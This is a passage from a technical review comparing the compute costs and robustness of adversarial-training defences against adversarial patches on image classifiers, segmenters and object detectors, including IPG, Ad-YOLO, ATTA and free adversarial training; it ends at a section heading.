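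Their next paper, *SEGGUARD* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2024), allows a partial check. It defends networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and compares a small generator with 64×64 output to a larger one with 256×512 output, each with and without target classes. The table shows the results under new 300×600 patches optimized to make the network predict a chosen class everywhere. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the predicted and true areas of that class outside the patch.

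| Generator used in training | DDRNet | BiSeNet | ICNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Small, no target classes | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Large, no target classes | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Small, target classes | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Large, target classes | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Without any patch, the undefended networks scored 0.78, 0.69 and 0.78, so the large generator with target classes came close to complete protection. DDRNet needed both changes, because neither the larger output nor the target classes alone raised its score above 0.44. The larger generator also had more layers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of finer detail and greater capacity.

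The attack in this table was the strongest of those tried that aimed for a chosen class. When any error counted as success, pixel optimization did less damage than a generator on two of the three undefended networks. Pixel optimization can in principle find almost any pattern that a generator can, so it must have stopped well short of the best patch in those two cases. Gittings and colleagues also trained new generators against the defended networks, and the best DDRNet still scored 0.75, which makes its robustness more credible.

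No patch defence published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use a generator in this way. For detectors, Li and colleagues build training patches directly from gradients, and *IPG* optimizes them incrementally, with a reported efficiency gain of up to 11.1 times. Generators remain common in attacks, but many of these attacks still require a long search for each patch. In two of the attacks that Zheng and colleagues used to test defences, a pretrained image generator makes the patch look natural, but the attacker must still optimize the generator's input against the detector.

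## Patches computed once, before training

Vax-a-Net's generator keeps learning for as long as the classifier does, so it always aims its patches at recent weights. The cheapest arrangement gives that up. A trainer optimizes a set of patches against a fixed model, stores them, and pastes them onto training images as ordinary data augmentation, like a crop or a change of brightness. Each weight update then takes one forward and one backward pass, as in normal training. If making the pool takes as many passes as $G$ weight updates, and training lasts for $N$ updates, the average compute per update is

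$$1+\frac{G}{N}$$

times the normal amount. The extra term shrinks if training lasts longer or several models share the pool. But the patches fit the weights of the old model, and training changes those weights.

This approach began with noise that covers the whole image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for an ImageNet classifier, then trained the classifier for five more epochs with one of the ten added to about half of the images. Before this training, a universal perturbation of at most 10 colour levels changed the predicted label on 93.7% of images. Afterwards, a newly computed one still changed it on 76.2%. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to perturbations that stay fixed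 during training.

A pool also has to be used for long enough to save more time than it takes to compute. When Mummadi and colleagues repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10, they computed a set of ten perturbations for every five epochs of training. Each set took about 4.3 hours, making the method one of the two slow defences in their timing comparison. At that speed, a set would have had to be used for about 100 epochs to take less time than attacking every batch with four PGD steps. The resulting networks were also less robust than adversarially trained ones with the same clean accuracy.

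### Many patches from one run

For detectors, making the pool of patches takes the most compute. In *IPG*, Wonho Lee and colleagues took 49.4 hours on one RTX 4090 GPU to optimize a single patch against a YOLOv5 detector. They used 23,453 photographs, a fifth of the training set of COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. The patch was meant to hide objects, so they optimized it to lower the detector's highest confidence score in each image.

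Their method, Incremental Patch Generation (IPG), gets many patches from one long run:

1. Go through the $n$ available photographs and include each one with probability $d/n$, independently of the others. With $d=550$, this gives a subset of about 550 photographs, usually within 50 either way. Lee and colleagues call this Poisson sampling.
2. Optimize the patch on that subset for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.001.
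3. Save a copy of the patch in the pool.
4. Draw a new subset, put the learning rate back to 0.2, and continue from the same patch.

The subsets change so that the patches don't depend on one set of pictures. The high learning rate at each restart probably adds variety too. The optimizer, Adam, initially moves each pixel by about the learning rate at each step, so on a colour scale from 0 to 1 a pixel can go from black to white in about five steps. A new patch may therefore keep little of the previous one.

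The table compares IPG with the conventional method. Attack success is the share of objects that the detector misses, averaged over the patches.

| Method | Photographs per patch | Patches | Total hours | Hours per patch | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 23,453 | 1 | 49.40 | 49.4 | 0.669 |
| IPG | 550 | 25 | 112.55 | 4.5 | 0.600 |
| IPG | 450 | 25 | 92.96 | 3.7 | 0.592 |
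| IPG | 350 | 25 | 74.65 | 3.0 | 0.584 |
| IPG | 250 | 25 | 52.25 | 2.1 | 0.579 |

The advertised efficiency gain of 11.1 times is a ratio of patches per hour, measured with 550 photographs. With 250 photographs, the gain is almost 24 times, and generating 25 patches takes only three hours longer than generating one conventional patch. Attack success is only 0.021 lower with the smallest subset than with the largest.

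Most of the saving probably comes from using fewer photographs, and the incremental part may add little. Lee and colleagues did not test starting from random pixels on each small subset. Bayer and colleagues did something similar with a YOLOv10 detector and a small set of photographs of people. Each patch took them about 3.5 hours on the same type of graphics processor. This is in the same range as IPG's times, though the comparison is rough because the detector and patch size were different.

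The drop in attack success from 0.669 to 0.600 is also larger than it looks, because the measure counts objects that the detector would have missed anyway and objects that any square of that size would hide. In a separate test on the same detector, patches of random noise scored 0.525. Above that level, the conventional patch adds 0.144 and the IPG patches add 0.075, so about half of the benefit of optimization is lost. This estimate is rough because the two tests may have used different settings, and IPG patches scored 0.621 in the separate test rather than 0.600.

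Lee and colleagues trained a detector with 50 patches. If they made these from subsets of 550 photographs, making all 50 took about 225 hours. The attack would have processed 5.5 million images forward and backward, about the same number as in 47 epochs of normal training on all of COCO. "Almost free" therefore describes only the training done after the patches are made.

### Old patches and new ones

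For training, Lee and colleagues pasted the 50 patches onto COCO photographs at random and mixed these half and half with clean images. They mention 2,345 photographs for the 50 patches, which probably means 2,345 for each patch, since that adds up to almost exactly the size of the training set. They then tested the detector with the pool's own patches and with new ones, which they made by running the attack again on the finished model. AP here is on a scale from 0 to 1:

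| Detector | Test patches | AP | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Pool | 0.263 | 0.621 |
| After training | Pool | 0.755 | 0.162 |
| After training | Newly optimized | 0.300 | 0.588 |

Training cut the success of the pool's patches by 0.459, but newly optimized patches were only 0.033 less successful than the pool's patches were at the start. About 7% of the apparent gain therefore remains under an adaptive attack. The share is nearly the same when measured by AP, where 0.037 of the 0.492 gain remains.

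Lee and colleagues read the results more favourably, describing the small improvement against new patches as part of a significant gain in the model's inherent robustness. The attack success of random noise also fell from 0.525 to 0.178, which they take as evidence that the detector copes better with partly covered objects. Clean AP fell only slightly after the training, from 0.470 to 0.468.

The noise result may be a real benefit, but it makes the result for new patches look worse. Optimized patches outperformed noise by about 0.10 before training, and newly optimized ones outperformed it by 0.41 afterward. The detector had learned to handle squares not optimized against it, but an attacker with access to the finished weights could undo nearly all of that improvement.

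Unlike the pool, the new patches had patterns that were absent from training and were optimized for the retrained detector's weights. Lee and colleagues did not separate the effects of these two differences, which would have required a third set of patches, made for the original detector but left out of training. Bayer and colleagues had such a set, and all of their retrained detectors did better against it than the original detector did. Patches optimized for the retrained detectors still did considerable damage, which suggests that the change in weights is the bigger problem. A precomputed pool may therefore give some protection against an attacker who has only the original model, such as a public checkpoint that a company has since retrained.

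Computing patches before training also limits the benefit of a varied pool, because a pool that covers the original detector's weaknesses well could still miss those it has after adversarial training. Lee and colleagues plotted the detector's internal features for each patch and found that IPG patches were more spread out than conventional ones. They conclude that IPG covers more of the model's vulnerabilities. However, the plots describe the detector before adversarial training, and they use t-SNE, which does not reliably preserve distances.

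### A score higher than on clean images

After training, the detector had an average precision (AP) of 0.755 on images with the pool's patches but only 0.468 on clean images, even though a patch covers part of the picture and should make detection harder. Random noise also gave an AP of about 0.75, judging by the improvement of roughly 40 points that Lee and colleagues report. They present these scores as evidence of robustness and do not discuss why they are higher than the clean score.

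One possible cause is that the detector used the patches to find objects and draw their boxes, a shortcut that Li and colleagues try to prevent by randomizing patch positions. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many objects carry a patch, a detector may treat it as part of the object, which leads to false detections. They therefore gave each object only a 25% chance of a patch in training. Their tests also placed decoy patches at random positions in some images, which penalizes a detector that relies on patches to find objects. Their scores came out in the expected order, and detectors retrained on one patch at a time had an AP of at least 0.58 on clean images and 0.52 with plain grey squares.

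If the YOLOv5 detector used patches as markers, that would explain why noise helped it as much as the pool did, since the pool's patches started as noise and may still resemble it. It would also fit the low score under new patches, because optimizing a patch against the finished detector can remove whatever made the patch useful as a marker. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, fell from 0.744 to 0.709 on clean images. This drop is consistent with Bayer and colleagues' warning about false detections, but it is weak evidence because those images contained no patches.

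The test may also have reused training photographs, though this overlap alone is not a convincing explanation. Lee and colleagues say they measured attack success on COCO's test set, but Bayer and colleagues note that COCO's test-dev images have no public labels, so it is unclear which labelled photographs Lee and colleagues used. If the detector had trained on the same photographs with the same patches, it could have memorized some of the answers. But the original detector had also trained on COCO's training photographs, and it scored only 0.348 with noise patches.

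The patched test may also have counted different objects from the clean test. If it included only large objects, say, the clean score on those objects could be well above 0.468, and a patched score of 0.755 would not be surprising. The paper doesn't give a clean score for the photographs in the patched test or say exactly where the patches sat relative to the objects. Testing the detector on the same images without patches would show whether those images were easier, and pasting patches onto empty background would show whether it had learned to use them as markers.

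Until someone runs those checks, the fall from 0.621 to 0.162 is doubtful evidence of robustness even against the pool's own patches.

### The patch set behind Ad-YOLO

An older defence drew its pool from several versions of a detector. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, added a "patch" class to YOLOv2 so that the detector, which they call Ad-YOLO, would label patches as well as people. They trained it with a set of 200 patches called Inria-Patch, after the Inria Person photographs that they used to make it:

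1. Attack a normally trained detector, retrain it with the resulting patches, and repeat until there are three retrained versions as well as the original.
2. Attack each of the four detectors five times, from different starting patches.
3. Save ten patches at equal intervals during each of the 20 attacks.

Patches made for different detectors looked very different, while those made for the same detector looked fairly similar. Ji and colleagues used 160 patches for training and held out 40 for testing.

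Ji and colleagues state that Ad-YOLO takes the same compute as normal training, but this leaves out the compute used to build the pool of patches. Training each detector took four days on four GPUs, or 16 GPU-days, and each patch took one GPU-day. If that means one GPU-day per attack, the 20 attacks and three retrained detectors would take 68 GPU-days. Ad-YOLO's own training would bring the total to 84, more than five times the compute of training one detector. Running the attacks in parallel, as Ji and colleagues suggest, shortens the wait but does not reduce the compute.

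On new photographs, AP for people was 78.7 with the training patches and 77.8 with the held-out ones. This small difference is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle new attacks. Ji and colleagues do not say how they chose the 40 patches, and if they chose at random, most held-out patches would closely resemble training patches from the same attack.

Ji and colleagues also optimized a new patch against each finished detector. These patches cut the AP of the original YOLOv2 from 88.1 to 33.9, but that of Ad-YOLO only from 86.9 to 80.3. The first retrained detector, which had trained on patches without the extra class, had an AP of 58.6 under this attack. Training on ready-made patches alone thus raised AP under attack by almost 25 points, far more than IPG did against new patches.

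These scores may depend on a weak attack. The new patch was the only one optimized against Ad-YOLO, yet it did slightly less damage to that detector than the held-out patches. Differences in placement might explain the 2.5-point gap, but a successful adaptive attack should do at least as well as patches made for other models. The choice of loss may have weakened the attack. It lowered the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, which had worked best on ordinary YOLOv2. But Ad-YOLO also treats patches as objects, so the attack may have been trying to hide both the patch and the person, when a real attacker only needs to hide the person.

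Li and colleagues reproduced Ad-YOLO for their 2025 comparison of defences, and their version had almost no robustness. Under an adaptive patch attack, its AP was 39.0, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector, and its AP on clean images was 90.0, compared with 96.2. Against patterned clothing optimized to hide the wearer, its AP was 0.5. Ji and colleagues had not released their Ad-YOLO code, so Li and colleagues worked from the published description and replaced YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN to match the other defences. They do not say whether they made a new patch set for that detector. This is therefore strong evidence against the general method but weaker evidence against the original Ad-YOLO.

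Ad-YOLO does much better when the attacker doesn't design the patch to defeat it. Zheng and colleagues tested it with patches made for eleven undefended detectors, and it raised average AP for people from 30.7 to 63.1. They also retrained it on their own dataset, which has 94 types of patch from 13 attack methods. Across five attacks covered by the new training data, average AP rose from 67.6 to 74.2. For two clothing attacks not in that data, AP rose from 8.2 to 37.5 against an adversarial T-shirt but only from 18.3 to 22.4 against an "invisibility cloak" pattern.

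## Reusing old patches across epochs and training rounds

Patches computed before training stop working because the weights move away from them, but one update doesn't move the weights far. Suppose training takes a plain gradient step with learning rate $\tau$ on an image that carries the patch $\delta_t$. The loss under the same patch afterwards is roughly

$$L(w_{t+1},\delta_t) \approx L(w_t,\delta_t) - \tau\,\|\nabla_w L(w_t,\delta_t)\|^2.$$

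The update lowers the loss on this patch, but $\tau$ is small, so the patch keeps most of its effect and a few attack steps can restore the rest.

A trainer can reuse an old patch as the starting point for the next attack, which saves attack steps. The trainer can also keep training on the old patch unchanged, which helps the model stay resistant to it.

### Carrying noise from one epoch to the next

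Training normally visits each image once per epoch, so a perturbation stored with its image has to stay effective through hundreds of updates before it is reused. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this with faint noise in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They adversarially trained a network, made perturbations against the versions saved after each of the three previous epochs, and applied them to the newest version. More than 93% of the effect carried over, whether measured by error counts or by losses. Perturbations made against networks trained in the same way from other random seeds carried over less well.

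Their method, called ATTA, stores a perturbation $\delta_i$ for every training image $x_i$ and improves it in each epoch $e$. With one attack step per epoch, the update is

$$\delta_i^{(e)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta_i^{(e-1)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(w,\,x_i+\delta_i^{(e-1)})\big].$$

The steps add up across epochs, and one taken several epochs ago raises the loss about as much as a new one. On CIFAR-10, one step in each of ten epochs raised the loss as much as a 12-step attack from scratch. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one step in each of 40 epochs matched a 35-step attack.

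Random crops and flips get in the way, because they change where each part of the picture lies. Noise aimed at a dog's left ear lands somewhere else if the next epoch mirrors the photograph. Zheng and colleagues solve this by storing the noise in the coordinates of the original image, with a border added for the crops:

1. Crop and flip the image and its stored noise together.
2. Attack the result.
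3. Undo the flip and put the new noise back where the crop came from.

Without the third step, accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. Turning off crops and flips was no better, at 41.6%. The method also discards all stored noise every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, because the weights change quickly early in training and early noise soon becomes useless.

### How much of the speed-up comes from reuse

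The reported saving is large. The table gives accuracy in percent and training time for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Training attack | Clean | 20-step attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from scratch, 1 step | 93.2 | 22.3 | 435 |
| PGD from scratch, 10 steps | 87.5 | 47.1 | 2,027 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.7 | 51.0 | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.8 | 54.3 | 690 |

ATTA with one step was more robust than PGD with ten and took a fifteenth of the time. But ATTA was also about three times as fast as PGD with the same number of steps. Reusing noise doesn't make individual steps faster, so this part of the speedup must come from other differences between the runs. The most likely one is the length of training, since ATTA ran for 40 epochs while the older methods kept their own recommended settings. A better estimate of what reuse saves is the speedup from going from ten steps to one within ATTA,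 which was a factor of 5.1, close to the 5.5 expected from the number of passes.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, ran a more even comparison and tested with AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks that includes a gradient-free one. They compared ATTA with ten-step PGD and with a one-step attack that starts from random noise each time:

| Training attack | ResNet-18, accuracy | Hours | Wide ResNet, accuracy | Hours |
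|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.0 | 1.23 | 51.3 | 8.49 |
| Random start, 1 step | 43.0 | 0.22 | 0.0 | 1.67 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 42.5 | 0.30 | 46.8 | 1.70 |

ATTA was four to five times as fast as ten-step PGD here but three to four points less robust, so it did not repeat its lead from the original experiment. It did no better than random starts on the small network. On the large network, training with random starts collapsed completely, while ATTA kept most of its robustness.

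This collapse, which leaves the model resistant only to the one-step attack, is called catastrophic overfitting. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) traced it to the training attack suddenly failing to fool the model. In their CIFAR-10 runs, this happened around epoch 20 when the attack started from the clean image and around epoch 70 when it started from random noise. Starting from stored noise prevented it. ATTA can still collapse this way, however, and Huang and colleagues had to shrink the steps on the most sensitive images to get the best results from it.

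Even for faint noise, the evidence is mixed on whether storing old perturbations is necessary. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that random starts with a suitable step size also avoided collapse, gave about the same robustness and took less compute. Huang and colleagues had left the step size at its default, which may have been too large for the bigger network.

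Random starts are less promising for patches because random pixels are very different from the object-like patterns that fool a classifier. Starting from a stored patch can therefore help more here.

### Storing one patch per image

Nobody appears to have tried ATTA's per-image storage with patches, but the memory it needs is easy to work out. Take Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 training images and one 24×24 colour patch for each:

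$$24\times 24\times 3\times 100{,}000 = 172{,}800{,}000 \text{ values}.$$

At one byte per value, that comes to about 173 MB, which fits easily in GPU memory. Noise over the whole 64×64 image would need about 1.2 GB. The difference matters more for full-size photographs, because noise at 224×224 pixels for ImageNet's 1.2 million images would fill about 180 GB. Huang and colleagues had to shrink that noise to 32×32 between epochs to keep it in memory.

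One byte per value is slightly too little, because it can hold only 256 colour levels. Rounding would erase any update smaller than half a level, so very small attack steps would make no progress. Using four bytes per value avoids this and brings the total to 691 MB, which is still modest.

The position of the patch is harder to deal with than the memory. ATTA's noise always returns to the same part of the picture, whereas patch training usually pastes the patch somewhere new each time. The trainer has two options:

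- **Keep the position.** Storing the coordinates takes two more bytes per image, and the patch goes through crops and flips with the picture, as ATTA's noise does. All the earlier steps then still apply to the same surroundings. The model sees patches all over the frame, since each image has its own position, but for any one image it practises against a single spot.
- **Move the patch every epoch.** The model gets more varied practice, but some of the stored progress is lost. Kimhi and colleagues found that patches do most damage in certain "hot-spots", so a pattern tuned for one of these may do little elsewhere. Only changes that help in many positions build up over time, which makes the patch more like a printed sticker and less like a worst case for that image.

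ATTA's schedule would also need to change. Its one-step version moves each pixel by about half the noise limit per epoch, so the noise can reach the limit within two or three epochs. A patch pixel that starts at mid-grey has to move 0.5 on a colour scale from 0 to 1 to become black or white. If training discards the patches every ten epochs and updates each patch once per epoch, each step must be at least 0.05 for a pixel to move that far.

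A patch stored for a single image is also reused infrequently. On Tiny ImageNet with batches of 128, about 780 weight updates pass between uses. Metzen and colleagues update a shared pool of patches in every batch, and each patch is used about once every eight updates, so it was last updated against weights much closer to the current ones.

Jia and colleagues' experiments suggest that matching each perturbation to its image may not matter much. They compared three sources of starting noise for a one-step attack on CIFAR-10. Noise from the previous batch, which belonged to different images, gave 47.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training. Each image's own noise from the previous epoch gave 46.8%, and a running combination of gradients from all earlier epochs gave 49.0%. All three took 73 minutes. Storing only the previous batch of patches would take about 220 kB, but results for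 faint noise may not carry over to patches.

Any stored attack can also get stuck in a local optimum. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains an interpretability method against adversarial values that persist from batch to batch and are updated three times per batch. For evaluation, it starts new values on every batch and updates them more times, because the old ones might have gotten stuck during training. For the same reason, it makes sense to evaluate with new patches that are updated more times than the reused ones were on each batch.

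### Alternating between attack and retraining

ATTA overwrites an image's stored noise each time it revisits that image, so the model never trains on the older version again. *MemLoss* (2025) keeps adversarial examples from earlier epochs as additional training data, so that adapting to the newest attack doesn't make the model vulnerable to older ones again. Generating these examples takes no extra compute, but each one added to a batch still has to pass through the model.

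In experiments with a YOLOv10 person detector, Bayer and colleagues alternated between optimizing patches against the current detector and training it on those patches for 100 epochs.

Each patch starts from random pixels and is optimized for 150 epochs on photographs from the INRIA Person dataset. The loss penalizes the detector's confidence that a person is present, with extra terms that keep the pattern smooth and the colours printable. During optimization the patch is randomly recoloured, rotated by up to 30 degrees, tilted and resized.

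They tried four designs, with one or three new patches per round, and with or without all the patches from earlier rounds. Each person in a training image had a 25% chance of carrying a patch, drawn at random from those in use. The figures below follow from these settings and the roughly 3.5 hours that each patch takes on an RTX 4090 graphics processor, for five rounds of training:

| New patches per round | Earlier patches | Hours spent making patches | In use in round 5 | People carrying each one |
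|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dropped | 17.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | Dropped | 52.5 | 3 | 8.3% |
| 1 | Kept | 17.5 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | Kept | 52.5 | 15 | 1.7% |

Keeping old patches takes no extra attack time and about 3 MB of storage at most. But as the collection grows, the model trains on each patch, including the newest, less often.

Most of the compute goes into training the detector rather than generating the patches. Five rounds of 100 epochs add up to 500 epochs of detector training, which takes as many forward and backward passes as a single 100-epoch run with four attack steps per update. The benefit is that the detector trains on patches that have been optimized for far more than four steps. Shorter rounds might be enough and would save compute, but Bayer and colleagues did not test them.

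### What the detectors forgot

Bayer and colleagues made four more patches per round with the same settings and used them only for testing. They compared the AP under these patches with the AP under plain grey squares of the same size, which separates the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of a person. Grey squares alone lowered the original detector's AP from 0.59 to 0.52.

With one new patch per round and no old ones, the held-out patches lowered AP by another 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 and a maximum of 0.16. This left AP at about 0.42 on average and 0.36 in the worst case. Every retrained detector did better than the original against the first round's patches, but later patches lowered AP more, and overall the results were poor whichever round the patch or the detector came from.

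Using three new patches per round gave better results but also showed that the detectors forgot earlier patches. Each detector from the first four rounds resisted its own round's patches better than the next round's detector did. For example, the round-2 detector did worse against round-1 patches than the round-1 detector. Bayer and colleagues take this as a sign that three patches are not varied enough. Another 100 epochs of training without the old patches evidently undid part of the earlier training.

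Keeping all earlier patches removed this pattern. Later detectors then benefited from the whole collection, and the design with three new patches per round did best overall. But patches made for the hardened detector still left its AP lower than grey squares did, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to secure a detector against such attacks.

Classifiers can also forget how to resist attacks other than patches. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trained classifiers first against faint noise and then against a different kind of attack. Training on the new attack alone usually made them forget the old one rapidly. Repeating the old attack helped, but the results depended on how it was repeated. Two ways of mixing the attacks gave almost the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10 (50.8% and 49.5%), but the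 share of images classified correctly under both attacks was 41.6% with one and 29.7% with the other.

An average can therefore hide a serious weakness, and Bayer and colleagues' scores are averages over four patches. A real attacker would make several and use the best. Their test patches also all started from random pixels, as did those that made Metzen and colleagues' weaker classifiers look robust. The remaining damage is probably larger than in the published figures.

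It is less clear why three patches per round worked better than one when the old ones were kept. The detectors may have been more robust, or the patches weaker. To find out, Bayer and colleagues tested the patches on 21 other YOLO detectors that had not been trained with patches. They report that three of the six rounds of patches from the three-patch design left these detectors with a lower AP than those from the one-patch design, and they interpret this as support for weaker patches. But a lower AP normally means a stronger patch, so the result seems to favour more robust detectors, at least to the extent that a patch's effect on ordinary detectors predicts its effect on hardened ones.

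The same test suggests that the later patches may be useful for attacking other detectors. When training kept the old patches, new ones tended to reduce other detectors' performance more with each round, though unevenly. This effect tended to weaken from round to round if the old patches were dropped. Training a detector on earlier patches too may force the attack to find patterns that work against more detectors.

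### Would more rounds help?

Five rounds are too few to tell whether the process stabilizes. In every design, later detectors had a somewhat higher AP averaged over all the patches, but when training kept the old patches, the newer patches also got stronger.

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that training will converge if it alternates between updating the patches and the model without reusing old patches. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) analysed a simple game in which an attacker and a linear classifier each play the best response to the other's latest move. They may never settle, even though the game has a stable solution with a provably robust classifier. Similarly, rock-paper-scissors players who always beat their opponent's last move keep cycling through the same three moves.

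A classic remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves with equal weight. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* adapted it to universal attacks. Full fictitious play would require keeping every past classifier in memory, so the method trains a single network to approximate all of them. Bayer and colleagues' designs with old patches follow fictitious play only on the detector's side, where the detector trains on patches from all rounds. The attack targets only the latest detector, so any theoretical guarantee for fictitious play doesn't apply to these designs.

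Differences between the stages of the experiment also make its results hard to interpret. Patches were scaled to between 30% and 60% of the shorter side of a person's bounding box during the attack, between 75% and 90% during detector training, and 50% in the main test. The test patches therefore had less than half the area of even the smallest training patches, relative to the bounding box, which may make the training look less effective than it is. On the other hand, the patches were optimized on INRIA photographs but tested on COCO, and patches optimized on COCO images might have been stronger. Bayer and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches and add that other optimization settings could also produce stronger patches. They attacked only the person class, although the detectors had learned all 80 COCO classes.

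More rounds would require faster attacks, and Bayer and colleagues think that the way to get them is to optimize fewer numbers per patch. A 256×256 colour patch has 196,608. In separate work, Bayer, Becker and Münch took 375 finished patches and used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which they differ. A new patch is then the average patch $\bar p$ plus a weighted sum of these patterns $u_i$, which they call eigenpatches:

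$$p = \bar p + \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i u_i.$$

With 375 patches, there are at most 374 weights $a_i$ to choose. Patches built this way fooled a YOLOv7 detector without further optimization, and they can also serve as starting points for an attack. In another study, Bayer and colleagues compared five ways of compressing patches, including for use in adversarial training, and found that more elaborate methods had no advantage over principal component analysis.

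Using fewer weights saves compute only if the attack also needs fewer steps, since each step still takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole detector. Building the initial collection of 375 patches would also take about 1,300 hours, at 3.5 hours per patch. A collection made for an ordinary detector may not contain the patterns that work on a hardened one, so each round might have to add some fully optimized patches.

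## Updating patch and model from the same backward pass

Bayer and colleagues trained detectors on patches that each took hours to optimize. At the other extreme, a trainer can skip the separate attack and update the patch from the same backward pass that updates the weights. The simultaneous version of universal adversarial training did this for one perturbation shared by the whole dataset. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to noise tailored to each image. Li and colleagues' Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training (PBCAT) adapted it to patches on object detectors, and provides most of the evidence on whether it works for patches.

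### Repeating each batch

A shared perturbation gains a step from every batch, but noise made for one image stops improving when training moves on to other images. Free adversarial training therefore repeats each batch $r$ times in a row. With $\delta$ now holding separate noise for each image in the batch, one repeat computes two gradients at the current weights,

$$g_w=\nabla_w L(w,x+\delta),\qquad g_x=\nabla_x L(w,x+\delta),$$

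and then makes two updates:

$$w\leftarrow w-\tau g_w,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,g_x\big].$$

One forward and one backward pass supply the gradients for both the patch and the model. The trainer divides the number of epochs by $r$, which keeps the total numbers of weight updates and passes the same as in normal training. Ordinary adversarial training with $K$ attack steps needs $K+1$ times as many passes.

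The noise left after a batch's last repeat becomes the starting noise for the next batch, so the model's first pass over each batch uses noise made for other images. By the last repeat, the noise has had $r-1$ steps on the current images. With $r=8$, that is seven steps, and the average over all eight repeats is 3.5.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 8 colour levels. The table gives accuracy in percent and training time for a Wide ResNet:

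| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 |
| Free, 2 repeats | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 |
| Free, 4 repeats | 87.8 | 41.2 | 800 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 |
| Free, 10 repeats | 83.9 | 46.3 | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 |

Free training with eight repeats produced a model as robust as one from seven-step PGD training, in about a seventh of the time. Ten restarts of the test attack hardly changed the result.

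On ImageNet, the faster method produced a less robust model. Training a ResNet-50 with four repeats took 50 hours on four GPUs, and the model kept 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack. Two-step PGD training took 174 hours, but its model kept 36.3% accuracy under attack and was about four points more accurate on clean images.

Repeating batches has a drawback, because the model goes through the dataset $r$ times less often. When Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches in normal training, without any attack, clean accuracy fell as the number of repeats grew. Whether the method is "free" also depends on how long normal training takes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that free training needed over ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, while normal training can reach its usual accuracy in minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet. Researchers still use free training,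 for example to train all the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### When one-step training collapses

Taking one attack step per weight update risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a model still resists the attack it was trained on but suddenly fails against stronger ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports it with two different one-step attacks, so it is not specific to the usual sign-based step. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) shows that controlled changes to the training images can also trigger it.

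Like Jia and colleagues, *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the collapse to a training attack that no longer fools the model. It adds that nothing in the usual procedure makes the attack effective again. The paper also reports that most earlier remedies only delay the collapse on harder datasets such as Tiny ImageNet. Its remedy mixes each image's current attack with the one from the previous epoch. The more confident the model is in the right answer under the current attack, the more weight the old one gets.

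Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches to track its collapse. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The more frequent checkpoints show it falling from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but robustness fell by about three quarters, so minimizing the training loss would do almost nothing to undo the change.

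To prevent collapse, Pan measures robustness on validation images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if robustness drops sharply. This worked in every run, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it. The measurement has to use a strong enough attack, because accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

Shafahi and colleagues' free-trained networks show no sign of catastrophic overfitting, since raising the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered their accuracy by less than a point. But all of this evidence concerns faint noise, and nobody appears to have measured catastrophic overfitting in patch training. Metzen and colleagues' pool method still had 45% accuracy under its worst attack when it used only one step, so one-step patch training doesn't always collapse. Their single-patch network did resist familiar attacks and fail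 against others, but without scores from during training, it is impossible to tell whether it lost its robustness suddenly or never had any.

Checking with a ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images would take little compute. It processes 10,000 images forward and backward, which is about 8% of one pass through COCO's 118,287 training photographs, or 1% if training repeats every batch eight times. Some of those attacks should start the patch from a photograph.

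### A patch on half of the objects

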